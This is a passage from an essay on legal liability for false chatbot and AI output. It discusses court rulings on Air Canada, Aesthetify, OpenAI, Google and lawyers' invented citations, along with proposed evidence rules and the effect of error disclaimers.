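These shares of blame needn't add up to a fixed total. The user's carelessness doesn't make the developer's concealment less wrong. Courts, however, have to divide the financial loss. Under a rule of comparative fault, a court that found the user 20% responsible for a loss of £20,000 would award £16,000. Sometimes nobody is at fault. If no one had yet discovered that the two medicines interact, a careful pharmacist would have called them safe too.

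### Companies and their own chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. As DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the discount after his trip. It also linked to a page on the website that contradicted this. Air Canada refused him the discount. When he brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and, according to Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada*, that he could have found the correct policy himself.

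A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It called the first defence "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Low 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It rejected the second because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him false information, and that he lost money by relying on it. These findings made the airline liable.

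It seems fair to let customers rely on a company's website for information about its own prices. Under Hand's formula, Moffatt perhaps should have opened the link, since clicking it took almost no effort, but the airline could correct the mistake once, while every customer would have had to check separately.

A German court examined a similar defence in more detail. The two directors of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, call themselves Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. The two men are doctors but don't have that qualification. The chatbot also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine", a title that doesn't exist.

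The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained no false claims about the doctors' qualifications, and that people know AI makes mistakes. The court nevertheless treated the answers as the company's own conduct, relying on an earlier ruling about software that puts together contracts without human involvement. The company had decided to use the chatbot, even though nobody had decided on these particular answers. It could also control the chatbot, as it showed after the complaint by having it changed to prevent such claims.

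DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court banned the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also allowed an appeal, and the judgment was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

When a company changes its chatbot after a complaint, the change is good evidence that it can prevent the next false answer, but not that it should have foreseen the first. This evidence is enough for a ban on future claims, because German law doesn't require fault for such an order. So the ruling treats the chatbot's words as the company's without finding that anyone there deserved blame.

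California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, rules out a similar defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it autonomously caused the harm. According to DLA Piper, defendants can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that the claimant was partly at fault.

These decisions fill only part of Löhr's gap. Air Canada knew its own fares and Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications, so each could easily have vouched for the correct answer. But the developer of a general chatbot may know nothing about the two medicines.

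### Defamation and unsafe products

General systems also generate false statements about people and businesses. In *Machine Speech*, Sites (2024) asks whether the speaker in such cases is the machine or a human. One such case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe this and never published it. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings about errors, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters hadn't shown negligence or any harm.

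A Munich court was less lenient towards Google, whose AI search summaries had linked a publisher with scams and "subscription traps". The publisher argued that the system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. Google replied that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), the court attributed the summaries to Google and issued a preliminary injunction against most of the disputed claims. If the publisher was right, critics of the unrelated companies had never accused the publisher of anything, so it would be strange to treat the accusation as their testimony.

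The two cases don't directly conflict, since Walters wanted damages and the publisher wanted Google to stop. The readers were different too. The journalist had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's output, while people who search for a publisher's name may simply believe the summary.

Other legal actions concern a whole system, or how a company presents it, more than individual answers. In a Florida case that MacCarthy describes, the plaintiffs argue that design defects in Character.AI's chatbot software expose users, especially children, to harm. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI for deceptive trade practices, arguing that they presented their chatbots as professional therapeutic tools without proper medical credentials or oversight. To show that a company misled people this way, a state needn't show that the company vouched for any particular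 answer.

### Lawyers who pass on invented cases

Courts have had little sympathy for lawyers who rely on AI without checking its output, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from 2025, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who put its citations into the brief. Nobody checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge who handled the matter found the brief persuasive until he looked for the cases. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

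Such lawyers have almost no excuse. A client's case depends on the citations, anyone with a legal database can check one in minutes, and by 2025 lawyers had been reading about sanctions for years. The colleagues in *Lacey* might reasonably have trusted the first lawyer, but they too had a duty to check what they filed. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that in June 2026 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, warned lawyers who "ghost cite" cases to expect sanctions.

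### AI output as evidence in court

Courts also have to decide whether a jury may hear what an AI system produced. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. This rule covers an expert who uses AI, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who reports a match from a face-recognition program they ran without knowing how it works.

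In August 2025 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to Law360, the original text exempted "basic scientific instruments". After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 to revise and study the rule further instead of moving it forward. It also planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is still not in force in late 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated after the May decision that any version was more than three years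 from taking effect.

The revised draft compares AI output to an expert's opinion but calls for the kind of evidence people need about an instrument. Ordinarily, an expert must explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court may accept other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate. In its note, the committee also tells judges to consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result unless an expert can describe the system's training and show that errors are rare.

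This view is close to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, and it leaves no room for trusting a machine by default. The committee thinks the rule against hearsay probably doesn't apply to AI. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof that it is true. The usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, but nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

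The law professor Jeffrey Bellin disagrees. He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, though the officer generally couldn't repeat a neighbour's identification in court (reported in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He would extend the definition of hearsay to AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which outputs a court should admit.

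This would treat AI output much more like a person's word. But some of the exceptions depend on human motives. Courts admit what patients tell their doctors, for instance, partly because patients want the right treatment. An AI system has no such motive, so judges would probably still need evidence of how often it is right. The legal category was also chosen to keep bad evidence from juries, so it can't settle whether machines really testify.

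### "May make mistakes"

A notice that an AI system may make mistakes can give users a reason to doubt its answers, and a user who ignores it may deserve more blame, but that doesn't mean the company deserves less. MacCarthy imagines a car maker announcing that its brakes fail from time to time and that drivers shouldn't rely on them. Drivers would know about the danger, but the company would still be selling cars with bad brakes. MacCarthy argues that a company must make its product reasonably safe for the uses it can foresee, and anyone can foresee that people will ask a chatbot about medicines.

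The comparison isn't perfect, because no car is safe without brakes, while a system that is right 97% of the time may be better than anything else a user has at two in the morning. An honest notice helps that user decide how far to rely on it. It can also weaken the company's guarantee, just as a friend who says "I think so, but check" guarantees less than one who says "yes". But a company can't easily claim to have given no guarantee if it advertises its system as a source of medical advice and puts the notice in small print.

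The decisions so far fit this view. The warnings helped OpenAI against Walters because they affected how a reader would understand the output. Aesthetify lost even though it argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

A general notice also does very little to help users find the mistakes. Suppose 1,000 "safe" answers include 30 wrong ones. If the same notice appears under all of them, a user has no more reason to check one than another. If the system instead put a specific warning on 100 answers, including 25 of the wrong ones, a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with one in 180 of the rest. A user who ignored the specific warning would have a much weaker excuse, and so would a company that could have provided such warnings but chose to print the same notice under every answer.
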